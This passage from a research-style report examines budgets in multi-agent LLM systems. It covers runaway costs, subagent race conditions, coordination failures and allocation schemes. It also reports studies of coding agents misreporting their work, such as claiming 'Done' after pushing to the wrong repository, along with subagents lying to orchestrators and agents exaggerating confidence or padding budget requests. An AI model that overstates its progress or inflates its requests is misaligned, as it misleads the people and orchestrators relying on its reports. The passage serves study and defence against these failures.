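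Khan chose well-known GitHub projects that offered a budget setting or had a bug report about runaway costs. Khan then searched their bug reports for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway" and found 167 candidates. Khan kept the 110 that stated a loss, described a mechanism or included a maintainer's acknowledgement. These are the 63 overruns, 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline cases.

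Khan sorted the 110 entries by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Entries |
|---|---|
| An agent keeps repeating a failing call | 27 |
| The software tracks or displays costs incorrectly | 22 |
| The text sent to the model keeps growing | 13 |
| The software has no working spending cap | 12 |
| Spending gets out of control when an agent delegates | 11 |
| Other causes, such as stored data, images and ignored settings | 25 |

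These counts are approximate. Two people who coded the entries independently agreed closely on whether an entry was a bug or a feature request, but only moderately on its mechanism (0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

Where software has no spending cap, users often rely on a turn limit. Khan tested the turn limits of three frameworks on a retry loop with a spending target of two cents. All three overspent in 30 out of 30 runs because a turn can cost almost any amount. Two tools that tracked cost also overspent every time, because they checked the total only after each model call and so always allowed one call too many.

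The catalogue can't show how often agents overspend, because Khan picked projects partly for their cost problems and nobody knows how many runs finished without one. It also omits commercial products with private bug reports. Khan separately looked at 20 popular projects without filtering for cost problems and found likely cases in 12 of them. This doesn't measure how common the problem is across runs, since a project with thousands of users is counted even if only one run overspent.

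None of these mechanisms requires an agent to mislead anyone. An agent that retries a failing call all night wastes money, but the bill can't establish hoarding either, because it doesn't show whether another agent had too little budget as a result.

### Several subagents checking one balance

Subagents that share a token pool can exceed it even if the harness checks the balance before every call. Suppose the documentation, test and security subagents share 30,000 remaining tokens, and each is about to make a call that will use 12,000. The harness checks the balance and sends the call for each subagent in turn, before any of the calls finishes. It subtracts tokens only when a call finishes, so the balance is still 30,000 at all three checks. Together the calls use 36,000 tokens, 6,000 more than the pool held.

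Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on the order in which simultaneous steps finish. Khan links the catalogue's 11 delegation entries to race conditions.

The harness can prevent this by locking the balance while it handles one subagent's request and reserving the tokens it expects the call to use before sending it. In the example, the first two reservations would leave 6,000 tokens, so the harness would refuse the third call. Alternatively, the orchestrator can divide the pool in advance so that no two subagents share a balance.

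Khan tested the faulty code and both remedies with three subagents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The harness estimated that each call would cost 31 thousandths of a cent, but in most conditions a call cost 23 thousandths.

| How the code handles the budget | Cap | Calls allowed | Units spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance without a lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
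| Shared balance with a lock, in Python | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared balance with a lock, in Rust | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 (shorter prompt) | 0 of 30 |
| Separate budgets | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate budgets | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The 30 runs in each row were nearly identical, because Khan set the model to vary its output as little as possible. They confirm how the fault works but not how often it occurs in practice. The faulty code stays within any cap of 69 units or more, so a developer who tests it with a generous budget may not notice the fault until the budget is tight.

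The remedies were also wasteful at the lower cap. Two calls would have cost only 46 units, but the harness reserved 31 for the first, which left 29, too few to reserve for another call, so it refused the other two. It could have allowed a second call if one of the refused subagents had retried after the first call finished, when the balance had risen to 37. Dividing the 60 units equally gave each subagent 20, which was not enough for one call, so no work got done.

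In Khan's version with separate budgets, a feature of the Rust programming language prevents a program from compiling if it gives the same budget to two subagents. A correct lock prevents overspending just as well, but a programmer has to remember to write it.

After such a race, the pool is over budget even though each of the three subagents used a reasonable amount. The harness caused the overrun, so the orchestrator would be wrong to attribute it to the last subagent to finish.

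### Work lost among parallel subagents

The orchestrator can also waste a budget by dividing the work badly. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, gave 354 programming tasks to three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code. Each agent did every task twice, once with the option of starting parallel subagents and once without. With the option, the agents used 1.4 to 3.3 times as many tokens. Claude Code and Kimi Code also solved significantly fewer tasks overall, although all three agents passed more tests on the benchmark with the largest projects.

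Annotators then read the records of all 1,062 runs in which subagents were available and found 804 coordination failures across 650 of them. In the most common type, with 154 cases, the orchestrator started so much parallel work that it ran short of time or tokens for the essential part.

In one such task, Kimi Code had to rebuild tailspin, a program that highlights log files. It started 17 subagents to investigate how the original behaved and none to write the replacement. The orchestrator waited for all the reports before turning to the program itself, and ran out of time while still planning. The result passed none of 785 tests. Claude Code failed the same task in a similar way, because it kept starting investigators and critics until the deadline. The subagents were doing the work they had been given, and the orchestrator had decided how to divide it. On a usage meter, this would resemble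 hoarding by the investigators, because they used budget that the implementation needed.

Kimi Code also misjudged the time available when it rebuilt seqtk, a program for processing biological sequences. The task had a 40-minute limit. After 17.5 minutes, the orchestrator assigned the program's commands to 20 subagents and waited for the entire batch, assuming each subagent had up to two hours. Two subagents reported that they had finished, but the orchestrator took no further action. At the deadline, the harness stopped the other 18, five of which had written code but not reported it. The submitted program lacked some commands and passed 92 of 440 tests.

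In 42 cases, orchestrators also failed to recover work after a subagent failed. In one, a rate limit interrupted a Claude Code subagent that was looking for errors in a converted program. The orchestrator neither restarted the subagent nor did the checks itself, and the program failed one of its 148 tests. Restarting doesn't help much if the replacement has to start over. In another task, Claude Code assigned a stalled design job to a series of new subagents, giving each the same instructions and none of the earlier findings. After four attempts, it had produced only a configuration file by the deadline.

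### Giving up, being cut off and failing to reach the orchestrator

An orchestrator that doesn't get the result it asked for needs to know why, and can usually find out from the subagent's record. If the subagent gave up, the record ends with its final message, with work unfinished and budget left. If the harness cut it off, the record stops partway through the work, at a deadline, a cap or an error. If the subagent's reply never arrived, the record contains a finished report that is missing from the orchestrator's context.

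The seqtk run included two of these outcomes, though none of its 20 subagents gave up. The harness cut off 18 of them. The other two finished, but their reports did not reach the orchestrator because Kimi Code returns a batch's results only when the whole batch is done.

A subagent has silently abandoned its work only if it gave up without saying so. A subagent that the harness cuts off has no chance to write a report, and one whose reply goes missing may have reported honestly. These failures need different remedies. An audit can expose a subagent that gave up. To avoid losing work at a deadline, the harness can base each subagent's time limit on the time left and have the subagent save partial results as it works. Missing replies are less of a problem in Codex, which delivers each subagent's result separately.

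Li and colleagues counted 128 cases of subagents that were stopped too early, 17 of missing results from subagents assigned to check work, and 13 of finished results that the orchestrator didn't use. None of their 28 patterns of coordination failure covers a subagent that gives up or makes a false report, so their figures don't measure how common silent abandonment is. The pattern closest to misreporting, with 18 cases, is an orchestrator that declares the whole task complete without checking the combined result.

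### False reports in everyday coding sessions

Conversations between developers and coding agents contain more direct evidence of misreporting. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public software projects. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and kept 16,118 of them. In 22.6% of these, the agent had misreported the status of its work, for example by claiming that a test or an upload had succeeded. Only violations of the developer's explicit instructions (38.3%) and misunderstandings of what the developer wanted (27.0%) were more common.

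These percentages are shares of the objections, not of the sessions. They imply about 3,600 objections to inaccurate reports, or 18 for every 100 sessions. The true number of inaccurate reports is probably higher, because developers object only to errors they notice, and some fix the problem without mentioning it.

Inaccurate reports made up a growing share of problems between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of objections fell. Command-line sessions became more common during this period, and inaccurate reports made up 26.7% of problems in them, compared with 20.4% in code editor sessions. Within each type of session, the increase was small enough to be due to chance, so the overall rise doesn't necessarily mean that agents became less honest.

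The logs also contain little evidence of motive. When GPT-5.4 analyzed the causes of the inaccurate reports, 48% of its answers were that the log didn't show one.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, followed up 1,221 of these inaccurate reports. They kept a case only if the user had challenged a claim about the work and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. That left 395 claims, 339 of which had records complete enough to classify. Some claims fit more than one category.

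| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent wrongly stated that a program prints no completion message in its trial mode |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent called a new version healthy because of a check on the old version |

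The 69.3% is a share of errors that users noticed and agents admitted. A user has reason to object when a program reported as finished fails, but may not challenge a report that understates what the agent did. The sample therefore probably overrepresents overstatements.

Not all of the 235 claims overstate progress, if that means claiming more than the record of actions shows. In 110 of them, the agent called something complete when a required part was missing, which fits the definition well. In 71, the agent said the program would handle a condition that it did not handle, but some of those agents may have described their own actions accurately and written faulty code. In the other main group, with 56 claims, the agent treated a real edit or a limited check as proof that the whole program worked.

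Many of the false claims accompanied real work. The agent that sent its changes to the wrong repository had passed 225 tests. An orchestrator that checked only the test results would have accepted its report, so orchestrators also need to check whether the evidence supports the particular claim.

To estimate how common such reports are, Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random, took one report from each where possible, and checked its claims against the records. Of the 435 reports about completed or attempted work, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. This count doesn't depend on users having objected, but all the sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. One wrong detail in a long report was also enough to count, so the figure doesn't estimate how often agents falsely report that a whole task is finished.

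Correcting a false report also uses budget. In the 188 admitted cases with usable token records, agents wrote a median of about 5,300 tokens while dealing with the problem after the report. Some of those tokens went to work the agents should have done in the first place.

Yang and colleagues also built an automated audit, in which GPT-6 Astra compares each claim in a report with the record of the work. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they just asked the same model whether a report contained any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. Both versions could read the record, so the more detailed instructions probably account for much of the improvement. However, the researchers scored both versions against their own annotations.

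Both studies examined what agents told their users. Tang and colleagues merged the output of subagents with that of the agent that started them, and Yang and colleagues left the study of reports from subagents to orchestrators for future work. Neither study would therefore show whether a false claim began with a subagent.

### Orchestrators that trust their subagents

A false report from a subagent does more damage if the orchestrator passes it on. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on such reports without checking them. The evidence on some of its other models is more favourable. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card (a developer's published assessment) for Claude Mythos Preview, says some internal users found the model resilient to wrong conclusions from its subagents. This is their impression, not a measured rate.

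Newer models also appear to report their own work more honestly. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. According to system-card figures quoted in Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work was 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Claude Fable 5. The rate can be much higher on long file reviews, as OverclaimBench showed for Opus 5. A model that reports its own work honestly can still repeat a subagent's false claim.

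Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of misplaced trust. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as choosing a route, using only reports from four scouts. The researchers scripted the scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent received no warning, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so it could have identified the liar from the contradictions. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

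An orchestrator could create the same kind of overlap on purpose. In the 50-file security review, having a second subagent review ten of the files would add 16,000 tokens to the original 80,000. The orchestrator could then look more closely wherever the two subagents' findings contradicted each other. The method would work less well if both subagents ran on the same model and made the same mistake. Anthropic found that copies of a model often make very similar choices.

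Orchestrators can also miss important information even when every agent is honest. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, while each fact that favoured the right one was known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36%. A subagent may therefore fail to pass on what it knows because it doesn't realise it matters, or because the others have already agreed on an answer.

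Agents can overload a shared resource even when no reports are involved. When Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity, the agents set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One run had 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. Each agent was trying to get its own jobs done, and the agents had no other way to coordinate. A harness that limited each agent's request rate would have prevented this.

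### Misreporting and faulty coordination

The misreporting in the coding sessions was mostly overstated success. Khan's catalogue records faulty accounting and missing limits. The runs with parallel subagents lost work through poor planning, early cutoffs and missing replies, and agents in the queue experiment crowded one another out. These failures would still occur if every subagent were honest.

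The misreporting can't be traced to budgets, because neither study of coding sessions recorded how much budget an agent had left when it wrote its report. Data from Li and colleagues could help, because they published records of every run, including the subagents' actions, and most of their tasks had a deadline that forced some subagents to stop. Researchers could compare each subagent's final report with its actions and check whether reports became less accurate as the deadline approached. Subagents still working near a deadline may have had harder tasks, so a drop in accuracy would not prove that time pressure was the cause. The comparison would still give a first estimate of how often subagents mislead their orchestrators on tasks that weren't designed to encourage this.

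## Tests of systems that divide and enforce agent budgets

Many of the failures in these records began with a poor split or a missing limit, so better software could prevent them without making subagents more honest. Researchers have tested several such systems. Some plan spending in advance, one lets a subagent ask for more budget partway through, and others keep total grants within the orchestrator's budget.

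### Equalising marginal value

Suppose a job has two phases and a budget of 30,000 tokens. A phase that gets b tokens adds a value of

a(1 − e^(−b/k))

Here a is the most value the phase can add, and k measures how slowly it approaches that maximum. A phase given k tokens adds 63% of a. In this example, a is 1 for both phases, and k is 10,000 tokens for the first and 20,000 for the second.

In the best split, one more token would add the same value in either phase. If it added more in the first, the orchestrator could raise the total by moving a token there from the second. The value of one more token is (a/k)e^(−b/k), so the best split satisfies

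e^(−b₁/10,000) / 10,000 = e^(−b₂/20,000) / 20,000

Since b₁ and b₂ add up to 30,000, the first phase gets about 14,600 tokens and the second about 15,400. Together they produce a value of 1.305 out of a possible 2.

An algorithm can do this for any number of phases by searching for the right cutoff, the minimum value each token must add. At each cutoff it tries, it gives every phase tokens until one more would be worth less than the cutoff. It raises the cutoff if the grants exceed the budget and lowers it if tokens are left over. A phase whose first token is worth less than the final cutoff gets nothing. In the example, the second phase would get nothing if the whole budget were below about 6,900 tokens.

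The result depends on accurate estimates of a and k. If someone overstates the second phase's a as 2, the algorithm gives the first phase 10,000 tokens and the second 20,000. The true total falls to 1.264, below the roughly 1.305 from an even split. But the second phase's own contribution rises from 0.54 to 0.63, while the first's falls from 0.77 to 0.63. It therefore matters who supplies the estimates, because a subagent that valued only its own phase would gain by exaggerating.

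Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *ZEBRA*, tested a system in which a separate model, the controller, makes the estimates. The phases make no requests, so they can't exaggerate. Before the work starts, the controller estimates how many tokens each phase needs to reach half of its potential quality, and how many to reach 90%. For the first phase in the example, accurate estimates would be about 6,900 and 23,000. The controller also gives each phase a value of *a* between 0 and 1. That limit doesn't prevent the distortion above, because values of 0.5 and 1 produce the same split as 1 and 2. Ordinary software then fits the curves and calculates the grants.

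A second version of ZEBRA multiplies the values of the phases instead of adding them, because one failed phase can ruin the whole result. In the example, it would give the first phase about 13,000 tokens and the second 17,000. The second phase gets more than before because it is weaker and limits the product.

### ZEBRA's benchmark results

Hamri and Talgam-Cohen's main test used 150 programming problems and four phases in sequence: planning, breaking the plan into parts, writing the code and refining it. They first measured resource use on each problem without a limit, then set the budget at 50% or 80% of that amount. For comparison, they had the controller split the budget directly, without curves or an algorithm. The table gives each method's average score as a share of the score without a limit.

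| Method | Half the budget | 80% of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Controller names the split | 88.1% | 94.3% |
| ZEBRA, adding values | 92.0% | 98.1% |
| ZEBRA, multiplying values | 94.4% | 97.5% |

The gains came from the medium and hard problems. When the controller chose the split itself, it gave refinement about half of the money regardless of the problem. At half the budget, ZEBRA gave refinement 30% to 45% of the money on easy problems and 60% to 66% on medium and hard ones.

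An even split scored five to six points lower than the multiplying version on these problems. But on a set of 114 questions that required combining several facts, the even split did as well as ZEBRA. Both kept about 92% of the score achieved with no budget limit, compared with 83% when the controller chose the split. The three phases of answering these questions contributed about equally, and ZEBRA's average split was 31%, 39% and 30%.

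A simple rule based on past spending also performed nearly as well as ZEBRA on the programming problems. It gave each phase the share it had used in runs without a limit: 9% for planning, 5% for breaking down the plan, 15% for writing and 71% for refining. The rule matched the adding version of ZEBRA and finished about one point behind the multiplying version, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). A developer who runs the same kind of job repeatedly could therefore get most of the benefit from the harness's usage records. ZEBRA is more useful for new kinds of jobs, which have no such records.

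Since models estimate their own token use badly, the controller's curves could easily be wrong. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen tested this by adding random errors to the curves. Independent errors of around 50% lowered the average score by 1.4 points, which could be due to chance. When errors of that size tended to go in the same direction, ZEBRA did no better than the controller's direct split. Errors that lean in one direction are closer to what the earlier experiments found, since models' estimates there were usually too low. Giving a problem another problem's curves lowered the score by 1.6 points, and shuffling the curves among the phases lowered it by 2.6, which suggests that the original curves still contained useful information.

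The estimates also cost money. At half the budget, the controller's call cost the equivalent of about a third of the budget, and the main results don't count it. ZEBRA still beat an even split that had 60% more to spend, which suggests the call was worth its price. But when Hamri and Talgam-Cohen charged the call to the budget on the question-answering task, ZEBRA's advantage at half the budget was no longer statistically significant. These tasks cost only a cent or two each, and the call costs roughly the same for any task, so it would take a much smaller share of a large job's budget.

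Some of ZEBRA's advantage came from using more of the budget. When the controller named the split directly, 30% of the money went unspent, because some phases received more than they could use while others ran short. With ZEBRA, 20% went unspent. The unspent money is slack, although no phase had asked for any. The methods therefore spent different amounts. At 80% of the budget, ZEBRA spent more per problem and got less for each dollar than the direct split. At half the budget, ZEBRA's multiplying version spent almost the same as the direct split and scored higher, so better division explains at least that result.

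BAMAS, another system from 2026, controls cost by choosing which agents to use instead of how much budget each one gets. According to Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, it picks a team that fits the budget using integer linear programming, a method for finding the best combination of separate items under a limit. With a limit of one dollar, for example, such a system might choose between one expensive model and several cheap ones. A policy trained by trial and error then decides how the team members work together. ZEBRA needs no training, but it takes the models and the order of the phases as given. Choosing a cheaper model lowers the price of each token but doesn't limit how many tokens an agent uses, so a team chosen this way still needs a cap.

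### Letting a subagent ask for more

ZEBRA and BAMAS both make their decisions before the work begins, when nobody knows which parts will be difficult. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen tested a version of ZEBRA that redivided the budget partway through, but it did no better. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the subagent decide when the orchestrator should reconsider. In its system, PORCHESTRA, a subagent can pause at any step and send the orchestrator one of three messages. "Finish" returns a result, "revise" requests a change to the task or the resources, and "stop" abandons the current approach and gives a reason.

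In each message, the subagent describes its progress, makes a request and quotes tool output to support it. It can ask for resources such as background information, tools and more steps. If the orchestrator agrees, the same subagent continues with its full history, whereas AORCHESTRA has to start a new subagent and describe the earlier work to it. On two of the three benchmarks, the subagents shared a total of 300 steps, and each received 30 by default. The prompt tells a subagent to request more steps before it runs out, if continuing would be useful. If it runs out anyway, the harness pauses it and informs the orchestrator.

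In one task, a subagent had to find the 2020 population estimate for Greenland that Wikipedia showed on 1 January 2021. After 26 searches and page reads, it had found only figures for later years. It reported this and asked for access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator let it run code, explained how to query Wikipedia's revision history and set a budget of 15 steps. The subagent found the figure with its next action.

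Feng and colleagues compared PORCHESTRA with seven other systems, all with the same total number of steps. Its gains were largest on GAIA2, a set of 128 simulated office and household tasks in which new messages arrive and requirements change. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the subagent model, PORCHESTRA completed 55.5% of these tasks, compared with 44.5% for a single agent and 43.0% for AORCHESTRA. Its lead over the next-best system was 2.4 points on the original GAIA questions and one point on a set of 100 software repairs.

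Requests for more budget contributed to these results. When Feng and colleagues stopped the orchestrator from changing budgets but left the rest of the system alone, success on GAIA2 fell by 6.3 points, or about eight tasks. Blocking changes to tools or background information lowered it by 7 to 8 points, and blocking changes to the task itself lowered it by 10.2. Extra steps therefore mattered least of the four kinds of help, although the drops were similar enough that repeating the experiment could change their order.

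The messages did not make the system more expensive overall. In a comparison on GAIA2 with an older subagent model, PORCHESTRA cost about 10 cents per task and AORCHESTRA about 17. Messages accounted for 9% of PORCHESTRA's cost there and 35% on GAIA, where it was still slightly cheaper. Feng and colleagues also took tools away at random while subagents were working. Subagents that could ask for help recovered in 92% of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. Having the orchestrator check in every five, ten or twenty steps worked less well overall, because frequent checks interrupted the work and infrequent ones came too late.

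### Whether the requests were honest

Feng and colleagues measured task success and cost, but did not test whether subagents needed the steps they asked for or whether their progress reports matched the record. PORCHESTRA's results show that an orchestrator can make good use of requests from these models, but not how much the subagents padded or lowballed those requests.

The design removes some of the reasons for misreporting. A subagent that is stuck can say so without losing its work, and "stop" gives it an acceptable way to give up, which the rigid answer formats in the deception experiments lacked. The orchestrator can also compare the quoted tool output with the request. Removing this evidence lowered success on GAIA2 more than removing either of the other two parts of the message. But the subagent chooses what to quote, so even accurate quotations could hide unfinished work.

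The experiment also put little pressure on subagents to compete. Only one worked at a time, so a padded request could leave fewer steps for later subagents but could not take steps from one in the middle of its work. If several worked at once and shared a pool, each request would immediately reduce the steps available to the others.

Inflated requests could do more harm when they become training data. Feng and colleagues used subagents' requests to train a small orchestrator. A model judged whether each request exposed a mistake in the orchestrator's earlier instructions and, if so, suggested an improvement. Training on these suggestions and on rewards for completed tasks raised the orchestrator's success rate from 72.4% to 77.9% on GAIA and from 43.8% to 49.2% on GAIA2. If subagents habitually asked for more steps than they needed, the same method could teach an orchestrator to grant too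 many from the start. The judging model is instructed to disregard requests that the record of the subagent's work doesn't support. This should help, but the record doesn't show the smallest budget that would have been enough.

Without any new runs, the researchers could first compare the number of steps each subagent requested with the number it used. Large leftovers would suggest padding or poor estimates. To tell the two apart, the researchers could then repeat the requests with different consequences.

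### Keeping grants within the parent's budget

An orchestrator that grants more budget on request can promise more than it has. *Agent Contracts*, a framework by Ye and Tan (2026), prevents this with a conservation rule, under which the budgets an agent hands down may not add up to more than its own. The rule applies at every level, so a subagent that starts three subagents must divide its own budget among them. It covers each resource separately, including tokens, tool calls, time and money. Each contract records an agent's task, tools and limits, along with the conditions under which the agent has succeeded or must stop.

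The orchestrator can divide the budget equally, by each task's estimated difficulty, or on request, with an upper limit on requests to discourage exaggeration. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% as a reserve. When an agent finishes, its unused budget returns to a common pool.

In the release example, an orchestrator with 100,000 tokens could hold back 10,000 and give each of its three subagents 30,000. The documentation subagent uses 10,000 and returns 20,000, while the test subagent uses all 30,000. The orchestrator can then add the returned tokens and the reserve to the security subagent's grant, bringing it to 60,000. The final split is the same as under the uniform rule, and the orchestrator doesn't have to predict the three needs, but it does rely on the documentation subagent to stop when its work is done. If that subagent had spent the extra 20,000 tokens on needless checks,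 the split would still have satisfied the conservation rule, but the security subagent would have had only 40,000.

Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics, each handled by a researcher, an analyst and a writer. They found no violations, meaning that the budgets granted to agents never exceeded the total of 100,000 tokens. Agents could still overspend their own budgets, and one with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the harness stopped it.

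Like the cost-tracking tools that Khan tested, the harness could check usage only after a call had ended, so a call could overrun the budget. A harness can reduce such overruns by capping the length of each response and reserving enough budget for a response of that length before it sends the call. The reservation also prevents the race between subagents that share a balance.

A cap is most valuable against rare runs that never end. Ye and Tan recount a case from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for 11 days and ran up a $47,000 bill. They also tested limits on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. The limits reduced average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461 and made use far more predictable from one problem to the next. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. That difference of five problems could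 be due to chance, but a test this small could also miss a real loss of several percentage points.

The test doesn't show how much of the saving came from the token cap. The agents with limits had a cap of 50,000 tokens, a maximum of three rounds of revision instead of six, and prompts that showed how many tokens they had used. Since their average use was far below 50,000 tokens, the cap can have affected only a few runs.

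Ye and Tan rely on stopping agents because they see little point in punishing a subagent that stops existing when its task ends. They therefore hold the orchestrator responsible for how it divided the budget, and keep a record for later review.

### Accounting through crashes and lost replies

A system can also overspend a budget that its orchestrator divided correctly. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example with a budget for two paid requests. The orchestrator allows subagents A and B one request each, and B uses its own. A then sends its request, but the reply gets lost. After a while, the controlling software marks A as failed and returns A's share to the pool, and B uses it for a second request. A's original request then goes through, so the system has made three paid requests on a budget for two.

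The mistake was to assume that a request had not been carried out because no reply had arrived. When a reply is late, the software can't determine, even by waiting longer, whether the outside service never received the request or completed it but failed to reply.

Zhu and Wang's protocol therefore keeps the money set aside until there is proof either way. Suppose the budget is $100, divided equally between A and B:

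| Event | Available | Reserved | Unresolved | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B receive $50 each | $100 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| B makes a $50 purchase | $50 | $0 | $0 | $50 |
| A prepares a purchase of up to $50 | $0 | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| A sends the request | $0 | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| The time limit passes without a reply | $0 | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| A receipt shows that the purchase cost $45 | $5 | $0 | $0 | $95 |

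Every row adds up to $100. The full ledger has two more columns, for money moving between agents and money written off. If the service can prove that it never accepted A's request and will reject it if it arrives late, the whole $50 becomes available again. If it never proves this, an administrator can write the $50 off, but nobody may spend it.

The software saves each reservation before it sends the request, which protects the budget if a computer crashes. A crash can leave money reserved for a purchase that never happened, but it cannot leave a purchase without a reservation. Each request also carries a permanent identifier. If the software restarts and sends the request again, the gateway that controls access to the outside service recognises the identifier and returns the earlier result without making a second purchase.

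Similar rules apply to merging budgets. If two subagents pass their results to a third, the third cannot just add their reported balances, because both may include the same money. The ledger has to confirm that the two amounts are separate before combining them.

When subagents lose contact with each other, the system must choose between a shared pool and a hard limit. Suppose two disconnected subagents share a pool with $1 left. Neither can tell whether the other is about to spend it. If the system lets each spend whenever the other might be idle, both may spend the dollar and exceed the budget. Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol avoids this. To stay within budget, the system must either refuse at least one subagent or assign the dollar to one beforehand. Assigning the whole budget in advance lets subagents keep working when the network fails, but some of the money may go unused, as with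 any fixed split.

Zhu and Wang prove that, under stated assumptions, their protocol keeps spending within the budget despite crashes, repeated messages and late replies. They also crashed a small implementation at chosen points, and the limit held in every sequence of events they tried. Their checks caught a deliberately faulty version that refunded money after a timeout. They have not tested the protocol in a working product.

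The spending limit works only if all spending passes through the gateway, so an agent with its own password for a paid service could get around it. The gateway also needs the maximum cost of each request in advance. A provider's limit on response length can supply that figure for tokens, but some services set the price only after they have done the work.

### Misuse within the limit

A hard limit stops a subagent from using tokens budgeted for the others, but it doesn't make the subagent use its own tokens well. A security subagent with 60,000 tokens could run the same failing command until it had used them all, and the ledger would correctly record the total. The limit doesn't make budget requests honest either. That would require a rule that rewards honest estimates.

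A subagent can also tie up a budget without spending it. Zhu and Wang consider confused or malicious agents that never report that they have finished. Their protocol prevents such an agent from spending more than its share, but it doesn't force the agent to release what remains. In the worst case, that money is permanently unavailable. For the orchestrator, an agent that has only crashed can therefore have the same effect as one that hoards its budget.

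The ledger is most reliable for facts that the subagent does not record itself. A provider's receipt, for example, can show how many tokens a call used. If the only source is the subagent's own report, Zhu and Wang promise only that the entries will add up. The same limit applies to the success conditions in Ye and Tan's contracts. A condition such as "all files processed" protects the orchestrator if the harness checks it against the tool record. If the harness relies on the subagent's report instead, the subagent can meet the condition by overstating its progress.

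Giving a subagent a small initial grant and topping it up later limits how much it can waste or withhold. The harness could base each top-up on the tool record instead of the subagent's progress report. In the security review, for example, the harness could release more tokens only after confirming that the subagent had opened new files.

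## Tests of truth-telling rules on language models

A hard cap limits a subagent whatever its tendencies, but a truth-inducing rule works only if the subagent's reports depend on the rule's payoffs. Several studies from 2026 tested such rules on language models, usually by describing a payoff in the prompt.

### Auctions and matching rules

In the auction for a block of tokens described earlier, the highest bidder wins and pays a price set by the runner-up, so bidding one's true value is always a best choice. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran sealed-bid auctions of this kind among three agents, with 30 auctions for each of two Llama models. Each agent's prompt gave it a private value for the item, such as 40, 65 or 90 points.

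With both models, the bidder with the highest value won every auction. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly 90 in all 30 auctions, but the smaller Llama 3.1 8B bid its exact value only once. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that the rule's guarantee of honesty held only for Llama 4 Scout.

The smaller model's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100 and averaged less than one point below the true value. If the losers bid close to their own values, any bid in that range would have won at the same price. The model would then have neither gained nor lost by bidding inaccurately, so the errors look more like imprecision than strategy.

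Llama 4 Scout's perfect record is also hard to interpret. A model that just repeats the value in its prompt would bid 90 under any payment rule, even one where the winner pays its own bid and should bid less than its value. Albayaydh and Zhao used a single payment rule and didn't vary the prompt. Repeating the auction with winners paying their own bids would show whether a model responds to incentives, because a model that does should lower its bid.

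Matching rules assign people to places without payments, just as the uniform rule divides a budget without them. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested several in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* Under deferred acceptance, applicants first apply to their favourite place. Each place provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. An applicant can never gain by misstating its preferences. An adjusted version gives some applicants better places but loses that guarantee. Under a third rule, top trading cycles, participants point to what they want most and trade in closed loops, and they again cannot gain by misstating their preferences.

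Models reported their preferences truthfully much more often than human subjects did in comparable experiments with deferred acceptance and its adjusted version. Top trading cycles, unlike the adjusted rule, guarantees that lying cannot help, but it did not always produce more truthful reports. If the models had been calculating their best report, this guarantee should have made them more truthful. Training may instead have made them truthful by default, and they may deviate when a procedure confuses them. Hoshino and colleagues note that people also misreport under rules that reward honesty, sometimes because they don't recognise that honesty is best.

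The matching rules generally produced more stable and efficient results than free negotiation between the agents. In Albayaydh and Zhao's tests, three agents negotiating a division of five tasks reached agreement in only one of 24 attempts, though the strict message format may have caused some of the failures. An orchestrator that collects requests and applies a rule to them is probably safer than one that leaves its subagents to bargain.

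### How audited pivot scoring works

Agents gain little by lying under the matching and auction rules. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets up a case where lying is rewarded. For each of 200 web-search questions, six agents propose material, and a coordinator passes on the work of the two that report the highest confidence. Each chosen agent earns a point, so agents have a reason to exaggerate their confidence.

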